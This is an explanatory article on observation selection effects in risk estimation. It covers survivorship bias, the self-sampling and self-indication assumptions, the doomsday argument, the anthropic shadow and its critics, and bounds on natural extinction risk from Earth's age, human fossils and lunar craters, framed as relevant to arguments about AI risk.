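# Observation selection effects in arguments about AI progress and risk

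## What is an observation selection effect?

An observation selection effect is a distortion in evidence that arises because someone had to be there to observe it. Cosmologists and philosophers developed most of the theory while studying problems such as the origin of life and the size of the universe, but the same distortion can affect arguments about artificial intelligence (AI).

Three of those arguments are common. The first is that the risk must be low because no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe. But a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to observe it, so people will never find one in their own past, however dangerous that past was. This may lead them to underestimate the risk, an error researchers call the "anthropic shadow". The second is that engineers should be able to produce human intelligence because evolution did. But only a species that evolved intelligence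 can raise the question, so it would find that evolution had succeeded in its own case even if the process had failed on almost every other planet. The third is that the safeguards must work because the close calls so far ended well. But this may only reflect how events are labelled, since one that ends badly is called a disaster instead of a close call.

A filter changes how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion that the risk from AI is low, but the conclusion may still be true. Working out the size of that change takes a few definitions and some arithmetic.

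### Filters on evidence

The standard illustration is a fishing net. In *The Philosophy of Physical Science*, the astronomer Eddington (1939) described an ichthyologist who examines his catch and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. An onlooker objects that the sea holds plenty of smaller creatures, which slip through the net. The ichthyologist dismisses the objection because he considers anything his net cannot catch to be outside his science. Eddington meant the net to represent the senses and intellect that physicists use to gather knowledge.

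*Anthropic Bias* (Bostrom 2002), the source of much of the field's vocabulary, gives a plainer example. Someone catches a hundred fish in a pond, all longer than six inches. The catch is good evidence that the pond has few small fish if the net samples the pond at random, but it is no evidence either way if small fish escape through the mesh.

The net produces a *selection effect*, a distortion in the data that arises because some cases were more likely than others to be included. Bostrom (2013) points out in *Observation selection theory and cosmological fine–tuning* that a bias appears only when somebody draws conclusions from the data and ignores the effect. An angler who knows the size of the mesh can still reason correctly from a lopsided catch.

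One such mistake is *survivorship bias*, which means treating the cases that passed a filter as typical of all the cases that faced it. Bostrom gives the example of a young investor who reads that shares have beaten bonds over long periods. Most of the readily available figures come from the American and British stock exchanges, which have traded without a break for more than a century in countries with stable politics and steady growth. Elsewhere, wars, revolutions and currency collapses wiped out whole exchanges, so those countries have no continuous record. An investor who looks only at the two successes will probably expect too much from shares. This error can be corrected because the failed exchanges left some records. Bostrom cites work by the economists Jorion and Goetzmann, who pieced together the broken records of other markets to estimate the size of the bias.

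In an *observation selection effect*, the filter is the condition that someone must exist to observe the evidence. Evidence can also be out of everyone's sight because of an ordinary selection effect. Francis Bacon, writing in 1620, told of a man whom others showed a temple painting of sailors who had made vows to the gods and escaped shipwreck. The man asked where he could find the pictures of those who drowned after making their vows. Nobody in Bacon's day could inspect the seabed, but *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, the online version of Bostrom's opening chapter, explains in a note that this is still an ordinary selection effect because people on shore could have noticed that the sailors were missing. Bostrom's proposed test is whether a correct analysis needs a special theory of how to reason from one's own existence. Ordinary statistics is enough for the drowned sailors and for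 defunct stock exchanges.

Reasoning that starts from one's own existence is called "anthropic". The cosmologist Brandon Carter coined the phrase "anthropic principle" in 1974 and later regretted the word "anthropic", because the reasoning applies to observers of any kind, not only humans. The term is unrelated to the AI company Anthropic.

### How much a filter matters

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a belief in the light of evidence, and it is easiest to use with odds. For two hypotheses, $H_1$ and $H_2$, and a piece of evidence $E$:

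$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of two *likelihoods*. A likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true.

Suppose an angler thinks two hypotheses about a large pond are equally probable: either every fish is longer than six inches, or half of them are shorter. The angler then catches ten fish, all longer than six inches. If the net samples at random, the probability of that catch is 1 under the first hypothesis and (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, under the second. The odds in favour of the first hypothesis therefore rise from 1:1 to 1,024:1.

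If the angler instead uses a net that every short fish escapes, ten fish caught in it will all be long whichever hypothesis is true, so the same catch as before is no longer evidence for either one. Both likelihoods are 1, their ratio is 1, and the odds stay even.

Most real filters exclude only some of the cases they select against. Suppose the net holds a short fish one tenth as readily as a long one. If half the fish in the pond are short, then ten out of every eleven fish caught will be long, and the chance of ten long fish in a row is $(10/11)^{10}$, about 0.39. The odds end up at roughly 2.6 to 1. The catch is still evidence, but much weaker evidence than the same catch from a random net.

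In all three cases, the net affects the answer only through its effect on how likely the catch is under each hypothesis. In arguments about risk, it is easy to miss that saying the evidence was filtered is not yet an objection. The critic also has to say how the filter affects the two likelihoods. Evidence can still be informative even when the filter lets through only one kind of outcome. For example, if the rival hypothesis were that the pond held hardly any long fish, the coarse net would probably have come up empty under that hypothesis, so a catch of ten long fish would count heavily against it.

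Bostrom makes the same point about life. The emergence of intelligent life on Earth does not help us decide whether such life is common or rare on planets like Earth, provided that it would have arisen somewhere on either view. But its presence here is evidence against any view on which it is so rare that it would probably have arisen nowhere in the cosmos. Unlike an empty net, though, an empty cosmos would have nobody around to inspect it. Philosophers disagree about how much that difference matters, and they often discuss it using the example of a prisoner who finds himself alive after a firing squad has fired.

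### God's coin toss

The likelihoods in the pond example are easy to calculate. It is harder to determine how probable the evidence "I exist, and I find myself here" is under a given hypothesis, and there are two competing rules for doing so.

The *self-sampling assumption*, or SSA, is the rule to reason as if one were a random member of a set of actual observers, called one's *reference class*. *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, another chapter of Bostrom's book, gives a simple case in its favour. A dungeon has a hundred cells with one prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red, and the prisoners know this but cannot see the colour of their own. Each prisoner should think it 90% likely that their cell is blue. Few people dispute that answer, which holds even if the prisoners were not assigned to cells at random.

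The *self-indication assumption* (SIA) is the rule that, other things equal, one should favour hypotheses on which more observers like oneself exist. In its usual form, doubling the number of such observers doubles a hypothesis's weight. Those who accept SIA generally apply it together with SSA, updating the odds between hypotheses first on their own existence and then on their position among the observers.

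The rules give different answers in a case known as God's coin toss, where the number of people depends on the coin, unlike in the dungeon, which always holds a hundred prisoners. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum, 2000) sets out a version in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. The occupants know the set-up but cannot see or talk to each other. What should an occupant think about the coin, before and after reading their room number?

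Under SSA, an occupant who has not yet seen the room number gives heads and tails even odds, because the coin is fair. The occupant then learns that the room is one of the first ten. This was certain if the coin landed heads, but had a probability of only 1/100 if it landed tails, since only ten of the thousand rooms fit. The odds therefore become 100 to 1 for heads, a probability of about 99%.

Under SIA, the occupant starts with odds of 100 to 1 for tails just from existing, because tails creates a hundred times as many people as heads. Learning that the room is among the first ten then multiplies the odds by 100 in favor of heads, as it did under SSA, which makes them even.

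| Rule | Odds before seeing the number | Odds after learning it is from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1 to 1 | 100 to 1 for heads |
| SIA | 100 to 1 for tails | 1 to 1 |

The two rules agree on how strongly the room number counts as evidence. Saying "even odds" at both stages is incoherent, even though the coin was fair. An occupant who discovered they were in room 11 or higher would know that the coin landed tails. Since that discovery would raise the probability of tails, discovering a low number must reduce it. Bostrom uses this argument, in a variant where the occupants learn the colour of their beards, to show that one's position among the observers is evidence.

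The disagreement is over the starting odds, and Olum illustrates it with two laboratory experiments. In the first, an experimenter has a large pool of volunteers and picks ten at random if a coin lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. A volunteer who is picked should favour tails at 100 to 1, because being picked was a hundred times more likely if the coin landed tails. In the second, the experimenter promises one particular volunteer a place and fills the remaining places with other people. That volunteer learns nothing from taking part and should start at even odds. The first experiment yields the SIA answers and the second yields the SSA answers, so the choice between them depends on whether existing is more like being picked at random or having a guaranteed place.

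Olum thinks it is like the draw. Every occupant in God's coin toss can reason in the same way, but at most ten people could have the guarantee, so if the coin lands tails, the rest of the thousand must lack it. He also notes that SSA produces a strange jump in probability. Suppose tails creates ten billion people and heads creates some smaller number. Under SSA, an occupant who has not seen the room number gives heads a probability of one half even if heads would create only one person, but zero if heads would create nobody. Under SIA, the probability falls smoothly toward zero as the number falls. Bostrom and Ćirković reply in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* that SIA is odd too, because it shifts belief towards worlds with more observers before any astronomical or biological evidence comes in, solely on the ground that one exists.

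Another difficulty with SSA is that someone must decide who belongs in the reference class. Olum changes the coin toss so that tails fills rooms 11 to 1,000 with chimpanzees, and asks what a human in one of the first ten rooms should believe. If chimpanzees count as members of the class, the odds are 100 to 1 for heads, as before. If they do not, a human was certain to be in one of the first ten rooms, and the odds are even. SSA's answer therefore depends on a question about the minds of chimpanzees, even though the occupant already knows that he or she is human. Under SIA the odds are even either way, because counting chimpanzees raises the starting odds for tails by the same factor that learning the room number lowers them. Bostrom is fairly confident that rocks and bacteria do not belong in the class, but he lists Neanderthals, people who have never thought about the problem, and superintelligent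 computers among the unclear cases.

This matters only when rival hypotheses imply different numbers of observers, as hypotheses about human extinction do, because SIA otherwise has no effect.

### An unwelcome consequence of each rule

Philosophers have not settled between the two rules, largely because each leads somewhere that few people want to go.

SSA leads to the doomsday argument. Carter devised the argument but did not publish it, and the philosopher John Leslie was the first to discuss it in print. *The Doomsday Argument*, also from Bostrom's book, compares two hypotheses, that 200 billion humans will ever live or that 200 trillion will. About 60 billion had been born by the start of this century. Suppose someone who has studied risks such as nuclear war and asteroids gives the smaller total a probability of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. If one is a random member of all the humans who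 will ever live, the chance of being roughly the 60-billionth is a thousand times greater on the smaller total. The odds become 1,000 to 19, and the probability that humanity ends early rises from 5% to about 98%.

The doomsday argument has the same structure as God's coin toss after the occupant has seen a low room number. Leslie noted that the argument only shifts whatever probability one started with, and that people can still improve their chances by acting on the dangers. Even so, most people find it suspicious that one's place in the order of births could alone justify such a large shift. Olum illustrates the problem with a gambler who is about to throw fair dice and will spend any winnings on space colonies, which would greatly increase the number of people who ever live. The doomsday argument implies that she should think her chance of winning is lower than the dice alone would make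 it.

SIA removes the problem. The larger total has a thousand times as many people, so SIA multiplies its odds by a thousand. Taking birth order into account then divides those odds by a thousand, so the probability of an early end stays at 5%.

SIA has a drawback when people do not know their place in the order. Bostrom and Ćirković imagine physicists who have narrowed the theory of everything down to two candidates that fit the evidence equally well. One theory implies a cosmos with a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times more. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to settle the matter, but a "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the theory with more observers a trillion times more likely. Olum accepts that the philosopher would be right if the two theories started out equally probable, but he doubts that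 they would. People refuse to give a stranger one dollar on the promise of ten tomorrow, and they still refuse if the promise is ten million, so their trust must fall at least as fast as the offer rises. Perhaps a theory's initial probability should likewise fall in proportion to the size of the universe it describes.

Bostrom and Ćirković answer with a second pair of theories, which agree about the size of the cosmos and differ only in how densely observers populate it. The philosopher bets on the crowded theory, but the experiment favors the other one. The experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of giving a misleading result, so by Bayes' rule the philosopher's odds fall from a trillion to one to a million to one, and the philosopher bets on the crowded theory again. Bostrom and Ćirković reject SIA for this reason, but they do not accept the doomsday argument either. On their view, SSA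 is correct only in special cases, and the right reference class can vary between moments of a person's life. The doomsday conclusion then rests on assumptions about the reference class that a reasonable person may reject.

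## Why might a record without catastrophes understate the danger?

Philosophers disagree about how to count observers, but the case for distrusting a record without catastrophes starts from a simple model with only two probabilities. Ćirković (2007) set out the model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) used it to argue that risk estimates based on history come out too low for any disaster that could have wiped out the people making them.

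### Counting only the survivors

Take a single kind of disaster, such as an eruption on the scale of Toba, a volcano in Sumatra that erupted about 74,000 years ago. Let $P$ be the chance that the disaster happens during some stretch of the past, and let $Q$ be the chance that humans survive it if it does. History can then go three ways:

- no disaster, with probability $1-P$
- a disaster that humans survive, with probability $PQ$
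- a disaster that kills everyone, with probability $P(1-Q)$

Only the first two leave anyone to look back. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the survivors' past contains the disaster is

$$P(\text{disaster} \mid \text{survival}) = \frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}$$

This is lower than $P$ whenever the disaster is possible but not certain, and might have killed everyone.

In the authors' example, a Toba-like eruption has an even chance of happening in a million years of human evolution ($P = 0.5$), and humans have a one in ten chance of surviving it ($Q = 0.1$). Imagine a thousand planets like Earth. The eruption happens on 500 of them, and people survive on 50 of those. On the other 500 there is no eruption and everyone survives. So 550 planets still have people, and only 50 of those, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. Anyone who took 1/11 as the chance of an eruption would underestimate the true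 chance, 1/2, by a factor of 5.5.

Ćirković calls this factor the "overconfidence parameter". In general it equals $(1-P+PQ)/Q$, and it depends heavily on how deadly the disaster is. With $P$ held at 0.5, the formula gives:

| Chance of surviving the disaster ($Q$) | Share of surviving histories that contain it | Factor by which that share understates $P$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 47% | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 1.5 |
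| 0.1 | 9% | 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 50.5 |

The factor also grows as the disaster becomes rarer, and approaches $1/Q$. For a very rare disaster with $Q = 0.1$, it would be close to 10.

If nobody can survive the disaster, $Q$ is zero and no surviving history contains it. Observers would find the same clean record whether $P$, the chance of disaster, had been one in a thousand or 999 in a thousand. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for such events. Thomas (2024) rejects that conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* and also objects to the two later attempted corrections described below.

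Ćirković and colleagues mainly criticise an argument about "vacuum decay" that the physicists Hut and Rees published in 1983. In this hypothetical event, empty space drops to a lower energy state, and the change spreads outwards and destroys everything it reaches. Some people feared that a particle accelerator might set it off. Hut and Rees replied that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years, with more energy than any accelerator could reach in the near future, and both are still here. Ćirković and colleagues object that observers would find the Earth and Moon intact however often vacuum decay happened elsewhere. They accept another part of the argument, that an accelerator produces far fewer dangerous collisions than nature does, but this shows only that accelerators add little to the natural risk, which could itself be high.

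### The shape of the shadow

Real disasters vary in size, and life can recover from some of them given enough time. The asteroid that struck Chicxulub in Mexico 66 million years ago was probably between 10 and 20 kilometres wide. It caused a mass extinction, but observers evolved afterwards. If an asteroid 100 kilometres wide had hit the Earth in the last million years, observers would not have had time to evolve again. The more severe a disaster, the longer ago it must have happened for anyone to be here today. Ćirković and colleagues picture the anthropic shadow as the region of severe and recent disasters that our existence rules out.

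A plot of Earth's known impact craters by size and age shows none that are both large and recent. This gap may illustrate the selection effect, but it is weak evidence because giant impacts are rare, so few such craters would be expected anyway.

They also sketch a model with a series of possible disasters, in which both the chance of each disaster and the chance that it is lethal are unknown. Observers who find several disasters in their past can infer that such disasters are not usually lethal, but those who find none learn nothing about how lethal one would be.

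The bias is likely to matter for hazards that could have killed humans or their ancestors, that are still poorly understood, and whose frequency people estimate mainly from traces on Earth. Supervolcanoes clearly fit this description, but a collision with a black hole doesn't, because astronomers can estimate its probability from what they know about nearby stars. This suggests that researchers could avoid the bias by finding evidence that would look different, even to survivors, if catastrophes were common.

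### The Earth's date of birth

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, looked for such evidence in the date the Earth formed. They were responding to fears that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven in the United States might trigger vacuum decay or create a small black hole or a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert ordinary matter into more of its own kind. They argued that the Earth's long survival does not rule out a universe in which the typical neighbourhood is sterilised every 10,000 years, because the few observers in such a universe would all live in places that had escaped by extreme luck.

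But those observers should also find themselves on planets that formed early. Suppose catastrophes strike each region of space at a constant rate, once every $\tau$ years on average, starting at the Big Bang. The chance that a region escapes for a time $t$ is then $e^{-t/\tau}$. Compare a planet that formed 5.1 billion years after the Big Bang with one that formed after 9.1 billion years, as the Earth did, and assume that observers take equally long to evolve on each. The later planet's region has to escape for an extra 4 billion years. If $\tau$ is 10 billion years, the chance of that is $e^{-0.4}$, or 67%, so the later planet is only slightly less likely to have observers. If $\tau$ is 1 billion years, the chance is $e^{-4}$, or about 2%. Almost all observers would then live on early planets, and the Earth's late formation would be surprising.

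How surprising the Earth's formation date is depends on when other planets formed. *An Estimate of the Age Distribution of Terrestrial Planets in the Universe*, which *Anthropic Shadow* cites for the Earth's relatively late start, estimated that about 74% of Earth-like planets are older than the Earth. *On The History and Future of Cosmic Planet Formation* (2015) gives 80%. Tegmark and Bostrom used a simulation of planet formation to calculate how improbable the Earth's date would be for each value of $\tau$. They ruled out values below 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence, 1.6 billion with 99%, and 1.1 billion with 99.9%. The last figure implies that the annual risk of a sterilising catastrophe is less than about one in a billion. They added that nature produces the dangerous kinds of collision at least a thousand times as often as accelerators do, so the risk from accelerators is below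 one in a trillion per year.

The physicist Adrian Kent, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, found an error in this argument. If a danger threatens planets only after they form, early and late planets have the same chance of surviving their first 4.6 billion years. Frequent catastrophes would then reduce the number of observers on both by the same proportion, and we could not infer the rate of catastrophes from the Earth's formation date. The calculation works only for a danger that could strike a region before a planet formed there and still prevent observers from arising on it. Kent points out that most of the dangers on Tegmark and Bostrom's list do not meet this condition. An asteroid cannot destroy a planet that has yet to form, and a supernova cannot sterilise one before it has life. A black hole or strangelet that arrived early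 would probably have moved on by the time the planet formed. Even hostile robots colonising space would be more likely to seek out existing planets than to wait for new ones.

The objection does not remove the bound for vacuum decay, which Kent does not name among the exceptions. A region that had already decayed could not form a habitable planet, so a constant rate of decay since the Big Bang would favour early planets.

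Tegmark and Bostrom also used the other planets in the solar system as evidence about some of the remaining dangers. None of them has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter. If each of the seven had faced a one-in-a-billion risk every year for 4.5 billion years, the chance that all seven would still be intact is $e^{-31.5}$, or about 2 in 100 trillion. This reasoning works only if humans would still be here had another planet, such as Mars, been converted. If converting one planet would set off a chain reaction that destroyed its neighbours, anyone alive on Earth would find the other planets intact, however high the risk had been.

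Kent also disputed the figure for accelerators, because on sufficiently cautious assumptions the Brookhaven safety study showed only that they carry less than a tenth of the natural risk, rather than less than a thousandth. Kent did not accept that one in a trillion is "reassuringly small" when the event would kill six billion people, the world's population at the time, and prevent all future generations.

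### The age of the human species

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) considered how long humans have already survived, which Tegmark and Bostrom had set aside as evidence. They assumed a constant extinction rate $\mu$ from all natural causes together, so the chance of surviving for $t$ years is $e^{-\mu t}$. They took $t$ to be 200,000, roughly the age of the oldest *Homo sapiens* fossils from Ethiopia.

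A high rate makes such a long survival very unlikely. To find the rate at which its probability falls to one in a million, set $e^{-\mu t}$ equal to $10^{-6}$ and solve:

$$\mu = \frac{\ln(10^6)}{200{,}000} \approx \frac{13.8}{200{,}000} \approx 6.9 \times 10^{-5}$$

The upper limit on the extinction rate is about 1 in 14,000 per year, and any higher rate would make humanity's survival even less likely. A less demanding threshold of one in ten gives a limit of about 1 in 87,000. These thresholds are probabilities of survival at a given extinction rate, so the second result does not mean there is a 10% probability that the true rate is above 1 in 87,000.

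A longer record gives a tighter limit. *Age of the oldest known Homo sapiens from eastern Africa* has since dated the Ethiopian fossils to at least 233,000 years ago, give or take 22,000 years, which would lower the stricter limit to about 1 in 17,000. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, the two limits fall to roughly 1 in 140,000 and 1 in 870,000.

None of these figures correct for observation selection. A species may need a long time to develop language, writing and science, and only a species that survives long enough can date its own fossils. To see how much this could distort the result, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled species that might go extinct before reaching "observerhood", the point at which a species can study its own past. They then recalculated the likelihoods for the species that reached it.

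In their simplest model, observers arise through a single chance event that is equally likely in any year. As that event becomes rarer, the likelihood approaches $(1+\mu t)e^{-\mu t}$, and the strict limit rises only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000, even though survivors would then need a great deal of luck.

If the extinction rate were high, the species that survived long enough to develop observers would tend to develop them early. Suppose species typically go extinct after 1,000 years and typically need a million years to develop observers. Most would die out first. The few that did develop observers would do so after about 1,000 years on average, because hardly any species would last much longer than that. Their scientists would find that their species had a very short history. Humans find a long one, so a high extinction rate remains a poor explanation of what they see.

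The paper also considers a model in which observers become more likely to appear over time, perhaps because the population grows, and one in which their appearance requires several chance events in a row. If only two events are required, survivors in the example above would still find a record of only about 2,000 years. The bias becomes severe when so many events are required, or the chance rises so steeply, that early observers are practically impossible.

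In the extreme case, a species always takes the same amount of time to produce observers. If that time is 195,000 years, every species that dates its fossils will find that it has survived at least that long, and only the last 5,000 years of a 200,000-year record are evidence about the extinction rate. A risk of 1 in 10,000 per year would then be quite compatible with the record, since the chance of surviving those 5,000 years is 61%. The short version of Tegmark and Bostrom's argument in *Nature*, which Thomas quotes, depends on a similar assumption, that observers need at least 4.6 billion years to evolve, roughly the age of the Earth.

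So a lot depends on whether observers could have appeared much sooner than they did. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think it would be overconfident to rule this out. If the risk were 1 in 10,000 per year and observers always took 200,000 years to appear, they put humanity's chance of surviving that long at 1 in 200 million, though the formula gives $e^{-20}$, which is nearer 1 in 500 million. They argue that anyone willing to believe in luck on that scale should also allow for the possibility that science developed unusually early.

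They support this with archaeology. Symbolic art and advanced tools became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but some had appeared in Africa as early as 164,000 years ago. The timing of modern behaviour therefore varied by more than 100,000 years between human groups, which counts against a rigid timetable. But art and tools are only part of what it takes to become observers, and nobody dated fossils until very recently, so the evidence for an early start to science is much weaker.

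### Records that do not depend on human survival

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also compared their bound with the extinction rates and lifespans of other species. The highest extinction rate they cite for a typical mammal is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, which gives each species about a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction per year. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median lifespan of human-like species is around 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. These figures all suggest a natural risk well below 1 in 14,000 per year.

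The fossils of those species are useful because most of the species could have died out sooner without affecting whether humans would be around to study them. A record is independent of our survival if an event could have entered it without changing the chance that anyone would be here to read it. The fossil record of other mammals is independent in this sense for diseases or competitors that kill one species at a time, but not for a disaster that would have sterilised the whole planet, because that would have wiped us out too.

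Other animals can also help show how deadly a past disaster was. *Anthropic Shadow* cites the possibility that the Toba eruption reduced the human population to about 1,000. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that people in South Africa thrived before and after it, and that most great ape species show no sign of a population collapse at the time. If the chance of human survival was 0.9 instead of 0.1, and the other assumptions of the original example stayed the same, history would understate the chance of such an eruption by only 6% instead of by a factor of 5.5.

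The Moon provides an independent record of asteroid impacts. The same population of asteroids hits the Earth and the Moon, but an impact on the Moon kills nobody on Earth. In 2010 Ćirković and colleagues considered this record unusable in practice, because researchers could not date enough lunar craters precisely. Mazrouei, Ghent and colleagues later estimated the ages of 111 lunar craters in *Earth and Moon impact flux increased at the end of the Paleozoic* (2019). A large impact throws out boulders, which stay warm during the lunar night and slowly break down over hundreds of millions of years. The researchers used measurements of this heat from orbit to estimate how many boulders remained around each crater, and so how old it was.

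*Earth and Moon impact flux increased at the end of the Paleozoic* found that the rate of impacts on the Moon rose by a factor of about 2.6 around 290 million years ago. The Earth's craters show a similar change, which suggests that older craters are scarce here more because there were fewer impacts than because of erosion. Hergarten, Wulf and Kenkmann (2019), in *Comment on "Earth and Moon impact flux increased at the end of the Paleozoic"*, argued instead that erosion could explain the apparent increase on Earth. Bottke, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2026), in *An 800-Million-Year-Old Impact Shower on the Terrestrial Planets*, found a similar rise on the Moon with a different method, dating large craters by counting the smaller ones on top of them.

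Erosion is an ordinary filter, but comparing the Earth's craters with the Moon's could also reveal an anthropic one. If the Earth's record were missing large impacts because they would have prevented human evolution, the Earth should have fewer large craters relative to small ones than the Moon has. Mazrouei and colleagues found no such difference among craters at least 20 kilometres wide.

This is reassuring about impacts of the sizes in their sample, but less so about the very largest. According to Bottke and colleagues, the Earth receives about 20 impacts for every one of similar size on the Moon. An impact that strikes the Earth once every 100 million years would therefore strike the Moon only once every 2 billion years, and a billion years of lunar history would have a 61% chance of containing none. But the Moon also preserves evidence of older impacts that the Earth has lost. Bottke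 and colleagues identify seven large lunar craters that formed between about 760 and 820 million years ago, which they attribute to the break-up of an asteroid. At that ratio, the Earth would have received about 140 comparable impacts, but almost none of its craters from before 650 million years ago survive.

Other stars provide similar evidence about other hazards. *A census of OB stars within 1 kpc* (2025) counts the hot, massive stars near the Sun, many of which will end as supernovae. It estimates that about 2.5 supernovae per billion years occur within 20 parsecs (65 light years) of the Earth, close enough to cause a mass extinction. *Sun-like stars produce superflares roughly once per century* (2024) uses four years of telescope data for each star, which add up to about 220,000 years of stellar activity. The Sun's own record, reconstructed from isotopes on Earth, covers only about 12,000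 years. The larger sample avoids the selection effect, but its results apply to the Sun only if those stars are similar enough to it.

Some hazards have no such outside record. Lunar craters cannot show how often the Earth's volcanoes erupt, and any signal of vacuum decay elsewhere would travel at the speed of light and reach us at the same time as the destruction.

All of these bounds concern natural hazards. Tegmark and Bostrom exclude human-made disasters such as nuclear war, except for accelerator accidents that mimic natural collisions, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues limit their result to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. Their bound still constrains claims about natural risks that modern life has made worse. Anyone who claims that a natural disease now has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of wiping out humanity must also believe that modern conditions,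 such as air travel, have multiplied the risk by at least 14, or 870 on the most optimistic bound.

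## Does the correction survive a full calculation?

The argument for an anthropic shadow is based only on planets whose people survived, and on how many disasters those people would find in their past. Two critics think this leaves out some of the evidence, because survival itself is a clue to how common the disasters are. If they are right, people can estimate the rate of a disaster from their own history in the ordinary way, even if the disaster could have killed them all.

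### A sky that might have turned green

Crisford (2022) made the point in *Against Anthropic Shadow* with an example in which nobody dies. Catastrophes strike a planet at random, at an average rate that its inhabitants do not know. Each catastrophe has a fixed chance of permanently turning the sky from blue to green. After a million years the sky is still blue, and the inhabitants count the catastrophes in their records.

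The inhabitants could copy the anthropic shadow argument almost word for word. Each catastrophe was a chance for the sky to change, so planets with blue skies have had, on average, fewer catastrophes than expected from the true rate. The inhabitants live under a blue sky, so their count is probably too low and they should raise their estimate of the rate.

The premise is true. If we ran the planet's history many times at one fixed rate, the runs that ended with a blue sky would contain too few catastrophes on average. But the inhabitants are trying to infer the rate, and for that they need the likelihood of everything they have observed. Let $r$ be the rate and $N$ the number of catastrophes:

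$$P(N=n,\ \text{blue} \mid r) = P(N=n \mid r) \times P(\text{blue} \mid N=n)$$

The last factor is the chance that the sky stays blue through $n$ catastrophes. It is the same for every $r$, because the rate affects the sky only through the number of catastrophes. It therefore cancels out of Bayes' rule, so anyone who knows $n$ can ignore the colour of the sky when estimating $r$.

Crisford then splits the same probability in another way:

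$$P(N=n,\ \text{blue} \mid r) = P(\text{blue} \mid r) \times P(N=n \mid \text{blue},\ r)$$

Here the second factor favours rates above the raw count, as in the shadow argument. The first favours low rates, because a sky is more likely to stay blue where catastrophes are rare. Both ways of splitting give the same product, so the two effects must cancel exactly.

Crisford found no convincing reason to treat existing differently from having a blue sky, but still called the post "extremely uncertain" because so many smart people accepted the anthropic shadow that Crisford saw a high chance of having missed something. Burock also sees nothing special about observers here, and argues in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* (2025) that the reasoning used to correct for observation selection applies to any set of things that might or might not have been selected.

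### Nine eruptions in 99 periods

The philosopher Teruji Thomas reached the same conclusion in a working paper of 2024, using a model close to that of Ćirković and colleagues. Before each generation on Earth there is a chance $P$ of a supervolcanic eruption, and life survives each eruption with probability $Q$. Jack belongs to a late generation. He knows $Q$, counts the eruptions so far, and wants to estimate $P$. Thomas makes three claims about his position:

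- The long survival of life is evidence that potentially fatal eruptions are rare.
- Given that life has survived, the observed frequency of eruptions is evidence for a true rate well above it.
- These effects cancel, so Jack should settle on a rate close to the one he observes.

Suppose life has survived 99 periods, 9 of which had an eruption, and $Q$ is 0.1. Jack observes an eruption frequency of 9/99, or 1/11. In the original Toba example, 1/11 of surviving histories also had an eruption, although the true chance was 1/2. Should Jack conclude that $P$ is about 1/11 or about 1/2?

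The complete likelihood covers both the number of eruptions and the fact that none was fatal:

$$\binom{99}{9} P^9 (1-P)^{90} \times 0.1^9$$

The first part is the probability of 9 eruptions in 99 periods, and has the same form as the probability of 9 heads in 99 coin flips. The last part is the probability of surviving all nine eruptions, which doesn't depend on $P$, so the whole expression is largest when $P = 9/99 = 1/11$.

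The likelihood conditioned on survival takes it for granted that life came through. In any one period the chance of survival is $1 - 0.9P$, and the chance of an eruption that life survives is $0.1P$. Among survivors, then, the expected share of periods with an eruption is $0.1P/(1-0.9P)$. This equals 1/11 when $P$ is 1/2, so the conditional likelihood is largest there. In general, if the observed frequency is $f$, Thomas shows that the peak lies at

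$$\frac{f}{Q + (1-Q)f}$$

which is above $f$ whenever some eruptions are fatal and $f$ is between 0 and 1.

Putting numbers on the two candidates shows how the pieces fit together:

| Evidence | Probability if $P = 1/11$ | Probability if $P = 1/2$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives 99 periods | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻²⁶ | 10²² to 1 for 1/11 |
| Nine eruptions, given survival | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.14 | 210,000 to 1 for 1/2 |
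| Survival and nine eruptions | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁶ to 1 for 1/11 |

The anthropic shadow appears only in the middle row. Nine eruptions are far more typical of survivors on a violent planet than of survivors on a calm one. But the middle row only shows how well each value of $P$ explains the number of eruptions, ignoring the evidence from survival itself. Jack wants to know which value best explains everything he has seen, including his own survival, and for that the top row far outweighs the middle one.

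If there were 10²⁷ calm planets, where $P$ is 1/11, and the same number of violent ones, where $P$ is 1/2, life would last 99 periods on only about 20 of the violent planets, and about 3 of those would have had exactly nine eruptions. Life would last that long on about 2 × 10²³ of the calm planets. Only one in 1.5 million of these would have had exactly nine eruptions, but that is still around 140 million billion planets. Somebody with Jack's record who knew only that he lived on one of the calm or violent planets should be practically certain that it was a calm one.

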